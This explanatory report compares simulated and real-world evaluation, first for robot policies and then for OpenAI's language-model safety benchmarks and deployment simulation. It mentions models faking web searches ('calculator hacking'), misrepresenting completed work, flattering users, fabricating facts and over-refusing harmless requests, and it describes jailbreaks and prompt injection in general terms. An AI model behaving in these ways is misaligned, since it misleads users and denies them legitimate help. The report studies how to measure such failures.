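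The researchers then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The simulator matched reality best with sliding off and no movement error. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score. The number of policy pairs in the wrong order by route score fell from nine to five out of 36, which raises tau from 0.5 to 0.72.

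Surprisingly, the simulation predicted real results best without noise, even though the noise model came from measurements of the same type of robot. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the model didn't reflect the conditions in their room. The noise that made the test less accurate still helped in training. With each of three kinds of visual input, policies trained with the full noise did better on the real robot than those trained with half of it, raising the route scores from 0.59 to 0.74, from 0.53 to 0.66 and from 0.33 to 0.44.

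The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high because the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the best of 22 settings and to report the result. They did not check the chosen settings on new policies.

### SIMPLER and the size of ranking errors

Kadian and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, whereas *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tested robot-arm policies trained on real data. It introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER and compared it with physical trials on two types of robot, using about 1,500 evaluation runs.

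They also introduced a measure of ranking errors that takes their size into account. Let Rᵢ be policy i's real success rate. For each pair of policies:

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality disagree about which policy is better, and 0 otherwise

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all the policies. Lower is better.

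Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 20% of real trials. One simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, so the policies' largest violations are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and the MMRV is 0.033. Another simulator swaps the last two, which gives largest violations of 0, 0.55 and 0.55 and an MMRV of 0.37. Kendall's tau is 0.33 in both cases, even though only the second mistake would matter much to a buyer.

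SIMPLER came in two versions. One matched the simulation to the real scene by pasting in a photograph of the background and copying the colours of the objects and the arm. The other varied the backgrounds, lighting, textures and clutter at random and averaged the results. The second version resembles hardening a test with visual noise.

The matched version predicted the real performance of six policies on three kinds of task better than the randomised version did. Its average correlation was 0.92 and its MMRV 0.056, against 0.78 and 0.143 for the randomised version. Most of the difference came from opening and closing drawers, where the correlation was 0.94 for the matched version and 0.49 for the randomised one. The two were almost equal for picking up a can, and the randomised version did slightly better for moving one object near another. Six policies are too few to be sure of such differences,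 especially as three were the same model at different stages of training.

Specific perturbations predicted real-world failures much better than a random mixture did. Li, Hsu and colleagues made matching changes to real and simulated scenes and measured how much the success of two policies fell. Moving the camera or changing the table's texture lowered success the most in both settings, while new lighting and extra objects had smaller effects. Plain new table colours lowered success by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, and new patterns by 25% and 24%.

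In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's own arm. The researchers tested whether this would also happen on a real robot by wrapping its arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of a policy that had been less affected in simulation.

Matching only part of the simulation's appearance to the real scene could be worse than matching none of it. In a test of three policies on the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with full matching, but 0.142 when the background and drawer were realistic and the arm was unmatched. Changes to physics had less effect on the ranking. Altering the can's mass, the gripper's friction or the drawer's stiffness changed success rates by up to 15%, but the simulated results still tracked the real ones well.

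A simulation that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one policy. *AutoEval* (2025) found that Open-π0 did very poorly at putting a toy eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulation, yet had a high success rate on the real robot.

### Perturbations repeated on a physical arm

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated and physical perturbations. Its simulated benchmark has 20 tasks and 14 types of perturbation, including changes to objects' colour, size, mass and friction. Individual perturbations generally cut the tested policies' success rates by 30–50%, and applying them all together cut success by more than 75%.

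The physical comparison used 3D-printed objects for four of the tasks and varied colours, textures, sizes, lighting, clutter and the camera's position. It tested only one policy design, PerAct, with one copy trained on real demonstrations and another in simulation. Each copy had three runs of 10 attempts under each condition.

The reported R², the share of the variation in one set of results that a straight-line fit to the other explains, averaged 0.61. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven perturbations, including table colour, lighting and extra objects, but only about 0.5 for the colour of the object being handled, the table's texture and the camera's position.

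Each point in the comparison is one run of one task, so R² measures whether tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality. If fitting a peg into a hole is always harder than sliding a block, for example, R² can be high even if the simulated perturbation is unrealistic. The study also tested only one policy design, so it can't show whether the simulation would rank different policies correctly.

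Its individual results are more useful for choosing what to test. Changing the handled object's colour cut real-world success by 83%, while changing its size raised success by 4%. A hardened test that weighted the two changes equally would give half its weight to one that barely affected this policy.

### Newer paired evaluations

Many later simulators are designed to reproduce particular real scenes. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a short video of a room into a simulation of that room. The preprint reports an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real performance across six environments, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy.

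That result depends on first giving the policies a short period of extra training on simulated images, to adapt them to the simulation's appearance. *SimFoundry* (2026) tested policies without this training and reports a correlation of 0.91 in its own simulated scenes, more than 0.59 higher than in PolaRiS. This implies a correlation of about 0.32 or less for PolaRiS in that comparison. SimFoundry's own developers ran both tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

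An earlier study of robot vision, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found a larger contrast. Scores on CortexBench, a general collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.48 with results on real robots, while scores in simulations built to mirror the real-robot experiments had a correlation of 0.90.

The table puts these comparisons side by side. Each row has the same real trials as its reference.

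| Study | Correlation with a poorly matched simulation | Correlation with a better matched one |
|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues (success rate) | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* | −0.48 | 0.90 |
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| *SimFoundry* | 0.32 or less | 0.91 |

In every case, the simulation that matched the real world more closely predicted real performance better, although the researchers were often evaluating their own method. As with simulated and real blur, a perturbation improves prediction if it reproduces something that happens in the real world, and difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Kadian and colleagues got their best result by stopping the simulated robot from sliding along walls, and adding movement noise didn't improve it further. The randomised version of SIMPLER differed more from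 the real scenes and predicted real performance less well.

Other recent papers report similarly high correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks, at several levels of difficulty. *H2RBench* (2026) reports 0.97, and a rank correlation of 0.94, for four methods on four tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used a learned video model in place of a physics engine. It ran four types of policy on four tasks from 20 matching starting positions and found strong correlations.

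As with language models, a wide range of ability inflates some of this agreement. *Interactive World Simulator* included half-trained policies, and *WorldComposer* mixed easy and hard conditions in one correlation. These results are good evidence that a simulator can identify a bad policy, but weaker evidence that it can show which of two good ones is better.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores with a more independent reference, the results of a separate programme of real-robot tests called RoboArena. On 752 real attempts at picking up objects, the correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation 0.98. For opening and closing things, where there were fewer real attempts, the correlations were positive but less certain. The benchmark can also add noise to joint readings, change the lighting and block part of the camera's view, but the RoboArena comparison validates only the ordinary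 scores. Validating a ranking under added noise would require physical trials with the same disturbance.

Even a simulator that closely matches reality can lose its value once developers optimise for it. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that minor differences from reality can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better real performance. To address this, it generates many different scenes for a single task, so that a policy can't easily overfit to one.

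Evaluators can also use a few real trials to correct a simulator instead of trusting it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this by testing some objects in both settings and many more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the correction is:

estimated real success = simulated success on all objects + average of (real − simulated) on the paired objects

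Suppose a policy succeeds with 70% of 1,000 simulated objects. The evaluator also tests 50 of those objects on the real robot, where the policy succeeds with 60% of them, compared with 72% of the same 50 in simulation. Subtracting this 12-point gap from 70% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 58% for all 1,000 objects. If most objects have the same outcome in simulation and on the robot, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 50 real trials alone. If the outcomes often differ, the correction is uncertain, and the evaluator has to run more trials on the robot.

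## Safety tests for language models built from past failures

Researchers who test robots in simulation have to guess which disturbances the robots will meet, but a company that runs a chatbot has records of what its users typed, including the conversations that went badly. OpenAI used such records to replace a safety test that its models had saturated.

### From a saturated test to Production Benchmarks

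The old test consisted of requests for material that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. A language model graded the responses, and the score was the share that did not break the policy. By July 2025, scores had almost reached the maximum. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the risks and safety tests of a model that can operate a web browser, gives scores of 1.000 in six of eight categories, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two, which concern personal data.

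OpenAI concluded that the test no longer detected small changes in safety. In the same card, it introduced Production Benchmarks, a harder set of conversations modelled on real use. Both tests cover several languages, but most conversations in the new one have many turns.

Production Benchmarks, the new set, separated models that had scored alike on the old one. ChatGPT agent had matched an earlier model, o3, on the old test but beat it in all 11 categories of the new one, by 7.7 points on average. The lead was largest for threatening hate speech (0.891 against 0.746) and very small for personal data (0.932 against 0.925).

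In later system cards, OpenAI explains that it built the benchmarks around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This is a form of adversarial filtering that uses OpenAI's older models as the filter. If o3 was one of those models, part of the new model's lead over it came from selecting cases where o3 fell short.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, with its predecessor GPT-4o. The new model did significantly better on requests for help with illegal activity and significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual responses and found that they broke the policy but were of low severity, which the score doesn't take into account.

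### Category scores for successive models

The table gives scores for OpenAI's reasoning models. The first four columns come from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the last two from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
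| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | merged with hate | merged with hate |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
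| Violence (renamed gore in July) | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.973 |

Scores on harassment improved most between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and have changed little since. In several other categories, models now score close to the maximum even on the hardened test. GPT-5.4 scored 1.000 on extremism and on non-violent illicit behaviour, less than a year after OpenAI introduced the benchmarks.

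The apparent decline in GPT-5.5's hate score, from 0.943 to 0.868, came from a grading fault. OpenAI traced it to prompts asking for translations of text that contained forbidden content. Its policies permit such translations, which a content moderator or journalist may need, so the model was right to comply. Training it to score better on those prompts would have made it less useful.

A test built from past failures can collect such grading faults, just as filtered exams collect mislabelled questions.

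Some of the other changes reflect small numbers of conversations. Every extremism score in the table equals a whole number divided by 53, after rounding, which suggests that the category has only 53 conversations. GPT-5.5's drop from 1.000 to 0.925 would then amount to four failures. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were equally good, all four failures would come from the same model about 12% of the time.

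By the same reasoning, the gore category has 65 conversations, of which GPT-5.5 failed 13 in July and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19. That difference alone could be due to chance. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored lower still, at 0.600 and 0.585. OpenAI names gore as the only category where the GPT-5.6 models did not perform similarly to earlier models.

GPT-5.5's scores also changed between April and July. On violent illicit behaviour, its score fell from 0.979, the best of the first four models, to 0.940, the worst of them. OpenAI cautions that it tests the latest version of each older model and that results vary between runs. Even so, this drop of almost 0.04 is larger than most of the differences between models in that row.

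The July row for hate is the least reliable. OpenAI had merged the harassment test into the hate test, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the merged test after scoring 0.822 and 0.868 on the separate ones. But the three older models have exactly the scores they had in April for hate alone. Their scores apparently come from the old test, so the row can't show whether GPT-5.5 did better than those models.

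The scoring changed again in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate, which covers a model's actions as well as its text. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare the new scores with figures from earlier cards, so there is no continuous record of progress from 2025 to the present. The benchmarks are useful mainly for comparing models that OpenAI tested together under the same rules.

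### Two failure rates for harassment

A harassment score of 0.822 means GPT-5.5 broke the policy in about 18% of the selected conversations. In the same card, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns in ordinary conversations would potentially violate its harassment policy. The first rate is roughly 320 times the second.

Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of conversations. The 18% comes from conversations that OpenAI picked for being difficult. For the other figure, OpenAI took a broadly representative set of recent conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. Many ordinary conversations are about things like recipes or homework, where harassment rarely comes up.

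If 300 of every 100,000 turns were as difficult as the benchmark's conversations, a failure rate of 17.8% on those turns would produce about 53 violations. If the other 99,700 turns produced three more, the total would be 56, or 0.056%. The 300 and the three are invented, but the example shows how a model can fail almost one in five hard cases and still fail very rarely overall.

The overall violation rate can also change when the model doesn't. If a bitter election doubled the number of difficult turns to 600 per 100,000, violations would rise from 56 to about 110, while the benchmark score would stay at 0.822.

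OpenAI states above its scores that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Someone who missed that warning would expect 17,800 violations per 100,000 turns in production. The 0.056% figure also doesn't apply equally to every user, because people who often discuss heated personal conflicts will encounter the difficult cases far more often than people who use the model for spreadsheets.

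A single fixed factor can't convert a hardened score into a rate in use, because the factor differs too much between topics and between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a gender stereotype test of more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI selected because GPT-4o mini often gave biased responses to them. OpenAI considers these prompts ten times as difficult as normal traffic and divides the measured bias by ten. For harassment, the factor would have to be about 320 for GPT-5.5 and, by the same card's estimate of 0.047% for ordinary traffic, about 450 for GPT-5.4.

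When violations are rare, a few grading errors can account for most of the estimated rate. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 2,000 would produce about 50 false alarms per 100,000 turns, nearly all of the estimated 56. The estimate also leaves out the filters OpenAI runs alongside the model, which should lower the rate users experience.

A change in method can also make forecasts for different models hard to compare. In July OpenAI used a revised method to forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. But when it applied the revised method to both models, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from the new method.

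The two kinds of test can also show changes in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's sexual content (0.948 against 0.944), but OpenAI forecast that violations in ordinary traffic would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. Determining which is right would require failure rates from after the model's release.

### Attackers, distressed users and flagged errors

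OpenAI also hardened its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The older test, based on the public benchmark StrongREJECT, inserted a known jailbreak into a forbidden request and graded the response. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI lists scores between 0.985 and 0.995 for o3 and between 0.995 and 0.999 for the GPT-5 reasoning model, so the test could barely measure further improvement.

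Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a test that used fixed prompts with simulated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. A fixed prompt tests whether the model resists one known trick, so it can miss other weaknesses that an adaptive attacker might find.

The second change is to tests of how models respond to users in distress. Earlier multi-turn tests scripted the user's messages in advance, so they stayed the same whatever the model said. In the newer tests, a language model plays a user with mental health problems, thoughts of self-harm or a growing emotional dependence on the chatbot, and responds to the tested model's replies. The score covers all of those replies, not only the last.

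This test separated older models well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 scored 0.753 on mental health, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored close to the maximum, at 0.975 and 0.985.

A lower score on simulated distress doesn't necessarily mean more failures with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the versions released in ChatGPT in August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, significantly below the 0.967 scored by the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model on real traffic.

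The disagreement has at least two possible explanations. The simulated users may push harder than real ones do, since OpenAI designed them to be adversarial, which would make the test a poor guide to ordinary use. Or the online trial may be falsely reassuring because it included too few conversations about self-harm to reveal a modest increase. OpenAI says it will investigate.

The third kind of test starts from user complaints. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model respond. Another model with web access then checks each claim. In this test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often.

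The two results differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. If each claim is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an older model makes ten claims per response and gets 10% of them wrong, about 65% of its responses contain an error. If the error rate per claim fell by 23% to 7.7%, which is one way to read OpenAI's figure, the share of responses with an error would drop to 55%, provided the model still made ten claims. With a quarter more claims, or 12 to 13 per response, the extra claims would offset most of that gain. The share would be about 63%, only 3% lower than the older model's in relative terms.

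Which figure matters depends on the user. More accurate claims help someone who looks up one date in a long answer, but GPT-5.5 is barely an improvement for someone who pastes the whole answer into a report and needs it to contain no errors.

Flagged conversations also leave out errors that nobody noticed, which may do more harm than obvious ones. OpenAI has since added a set of fact-heavy conversations and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three sets, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the earlier default model in ChatGPT. The similar gains make it less likely that the improvement on flagged conversations came only from how OpenAI selected them.

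The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved less evenly. Its errors fell by more than 60% on the high-stakes questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. An evaluator using only one of the three sets would have misjudged how broadly Luna had improved.

All of these tests were still in use in the autumn. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on challenging prompts, multi-turn jailbreaks, simulated users and flagged conversations.

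Hardened jailbreak tests, like refusal tests, can favour overcautious models. OpenAI therefore plots how safely GPT-6 models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are with legitimate ones. It notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are harmless.

### Training on the cases in the test

Conversations that went badly are useful for both testing and training a model. If a developer uses the same conversations for both, the test score can rise without much change elsewhere. Even if the developer keeps the two sets separate, the test results can influence the training. After GPT-5's results, OpenAI wrote that it would work on all categories but particularly target threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, where scores had fallen.

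In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that a model will read and obey them. In OpenAI's older prompt injection tests, scores on attacks through connected services such as email rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.998 for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI acknowledges that it took the tests from the same data as its training examples, so they do not measure how well a model resists new attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the tests because recent models scored close to the maximum.

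In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of improving older Claude models, using a test of fictional ethical dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score but did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. One possible reason is that a model trained on examples close to the test learns to recognise a kind of scenario, while one trained on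 advice and explanations learns reasons that apply elsewhere.

The result matters for Production Benchmarks because a higher score alone doesn't show how broadly a model has improved. If the harassment score rises from 0.706 to 0.810, the model may have become better at handling hostile conversations in general, or only at handling ones that resemble its training examples.

Training a model on what a test measures does sometimes improve its behavior in real use. To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, OpenAI scored the model's responses to conversations representative of real use and trained it to improve that score. OpenAI found that sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a 64% drop. In early trials with real traffic, it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

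The training conversations in that case resembled those people would have with the model, which may be why the improvement lasted outside the test. However, the online figures were preliminary. If the training scores and online results came from similar automatic graders, the graders could have missed the same subtle forms of flattery in both.

The GPT-6 Astra card describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half come from an attacking model whose output OpenAI did not use as training data. Across five categories, Astra resisted between 91.5% and 98.3% of the attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted between 5.8% and 59.0%.

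Keeping an attacker out of training guards against memorised attacks, but the comparison with older models is still unfair because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those models. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected for that reason. Astra also improved against the multi-turn attackers, which OpenAI kept out of training and describes as quite different from the ones it trained on. This is better evidence that the training carried over to new attackers, because the multi-turn attackers adapt to whichever model they face.

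## Comparing safety tests with failure rates in ChatGPT

A hardened score can't be converted into a failure rate, but it would still be useful if a worse score reliably meant more failures after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Their test is unusually direct because the outcome is misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations.

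They compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. One uses scores on Challenging Prompts, the difficult conversations in Production Benchmarks. The other, deployment simulation, uses ordinary conversations.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
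2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade the reply for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

With a random sample, the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the deployment shares pₖ in the earlier weighted sum of failure modes, because each kind of conversation, such as hostile or distressed ones, appears in the sample about as often as it does in use. These shares come from conversations with the old model, though, so a forecast can be wrong if people use the new model differently.

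The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of them for unsafe content such as harassment. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. GPT-5 graded all the replies.

The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The method also replays only one reply per conversation, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

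### Turning hardened scores into forecasts

The hardened set covers nine of the 20 categories. The researchers compared successive models on it to forecast whether violations would become more or less common in ChatGPT. If the new model gave unsafe replies to a larger share of the hardened conversations, they forecast an increase.

Forecasting a rate takes another step. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

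log(rate in ChatGPT) = α × log(unsafe share on the hardened set) + β

For harassment, the three models' unsafe shares were 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0%, and their rates in ChatGPT were 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 per 100,000 replies. The best-fitting α is about 0.43. With that α, the forecast from GPT-5.4's unsafe share of 21.0% is about 48 per 100,000, compared with an actual rate of 63.4.

In the published figures, α is negative for two of the nine categories, sexual content and violent wrongdoing. It would be positive if the hardened set tracked real failures. On sexual content, GPT-5.2 had the best hardened score of the three models but the highest rate of violations in ChatGPT.

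With GPT-5.4 included, there are four models, which makes six pairs to compare in each category and 54 in all. The hardened set and the ChatGPT rates put 29 pairs in the same order and 17 in opposite orders. In the other eight, the two models tied on the hardened set. The average Kendall's tau is therefore about 0.22, a weak relationship. The models were also in use at different times, so changes in what people asked could account for some of the disagreement.

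### Which failures became more common

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that correctly predict whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues focus on changes of at least 1.5-fold because these matter most when deciding whether to release a model. The table shows the number of correct forecasts for the nine categories over three releases, with 95% confidence intervals.

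| Changes counted | Hardened set | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 7 of 13 (25–81%) | 12 of 13 (64–99.8%) |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 7 of 10 (35–93%) | 9 of 10 (55–99.7%) |
| Smaller than 1.5-fold | 9 of 14 (35–87%) | 8 of 14 (29–82%) |
| All changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 (40–97%) | 7 of 9 (40–97%) |

On the large changes, the hardened set did about as well as a coin toss. The two methods' intervals overlap, but both methods forecast the same 13 changes, so comparing them case by case is fairer. In five cases simulation was right and the hardened set was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time.

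Three of the five cases concern extremism. Every model scored perfectly on the extremism part of the hardened set, so the set predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is fair, because a test on which every model scores perfectly gives no warning of a rise in failures, and GPT-5.4's extremism rate did rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

But some of the extremism changes may not be real. The rate fell 2.5-fold, from 2.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 0.8 for GPT-5.2, but in a sample of 200,000 replies that is a drop from about four to about two, which could easily be chance. Without extremism, simulation's advantage comes from two cases, both involving violent wrongdoing.

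The 13 changes are also not fully independent, because they come from only three releases and three of the hardened set's seven successes were for hate. The researchers made nine of the 13 forecasts retrospectively, for models that OpenAI had already released and measured.

Neither method predicted small changes well. Some changes, such as a rise in graphic violence from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000, were too small for their direction to be meaningful.

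### Forecasting GPT-5.4's rates

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The table, from Williams and colleagues, gives violations per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, hardened-set forecast | GPT-5.4, simulation forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
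| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Simulation was closer than the hardened set in six of the nine categories. It was closer in all four where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only two of the five where the rate had changed less.

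In five of the nine categories, the hardened forecasts were also less accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

Part of the error comes from converting scores to rates with a line through only three points, which is easily skewed. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the hardened conversations about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted that violations would almost disappear, but they fell only from 13.3 to 11.4. On sexual content, GPT-5.4's hardened score got worse and violations did increase, but α was negative for that category, so the line predicted a decrease.

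The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, then:

score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. A sign-flip test compares the two methods using the difference between their scores in each of the nine categories. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs, 24 favour simulation at least as much as the observed differences do, so p = 0.0469.

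The final result just passes the usual 0.05 significance threshold. With forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release, p was 0.135. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, and p fell to 0.0059. It rose to 0.0469 when they fixed a mistake that had weakened the hardened forecasts. They had seen the outcomes by then, so they don't treat the final figure as confirmatory.

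### Where simulation fell short

Over all 20 categories, simulation was no more accurate than the forecast of no change. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. It had predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, and the rate rose instead. The simulation also underestimated how often replies would encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot. It predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000, a little below GPT-5.2's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1.

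Errors on common failures affect the average score more. Simulation lost the most on fabricated facts, where it predicted 127 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 322. Without that category, simulation would, on average, have beaten the forecast of no change.

Simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Any sensible forecast would correlate highly, because some failures are always far more common than others. Among GPT-5.4's 20 categories, simulated rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with actual rates, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is a better summary of accuracy, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports it as 1.5-fold.

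To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4, using the same model to generate new replies. Because the users' messages had been written to that model, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers mainly suspect that the problem came from generating replies through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

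Failure rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, so some of what the tests were meant to predict had little to do with the model. Changes in users' requests and in ChatGPT's standing instructions could both contribute. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations to reduce this problem.

OpenAI also ran and graded the whole study. Since GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies, a mistake it makes consistently would affect both sets of grades, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study therefore tests how well simulation predicts what GPT-5 will flag, which may differ from what users would consider harmful. Publicly registering the forecasts in advance limits the researchers' freedom to choose favourable results, but it doesn't correct grading errors.

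### Forecasts published with each release

The simulation forecasts that OpenAI published in GPT-5.4's system card, before the model's release, look much less accurate than the later ones. They predicted fewer violations for harassment, hate, sexual content and several other categories in which the study later measured increases. Seven of the card's 11 predicted directions of change were wrong by the study's measurements. In the nine categories that also have hardened scores, the published forecasts were right about the direction in four, and the hardened set was right in seven.

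The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its measurements in between. The card also seems to compare simulated replies from GPT-5.4 with real ones from GPT-5.2. If simulated replies tend to contain fewer violations than real ones, almost any new model will look safer. The study's directional forecasts instead compare two simulated rates, which cancels much of that bias.

Later releases have added little evidence. OpenAI described its forecasts for GPT-5.5 as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, it had changed its method so much that it said in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly check those forecasts against GPT-5.5's real rates.

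The same card predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health than GPT-5.5, misrepresent completed work about 30% less often, and show no calculator hacking. Among the unsafe-content categories, only mental health and sexual content changed significantly. Gore did not, although it was the category where Sol's score had fallen most on the hardened set.

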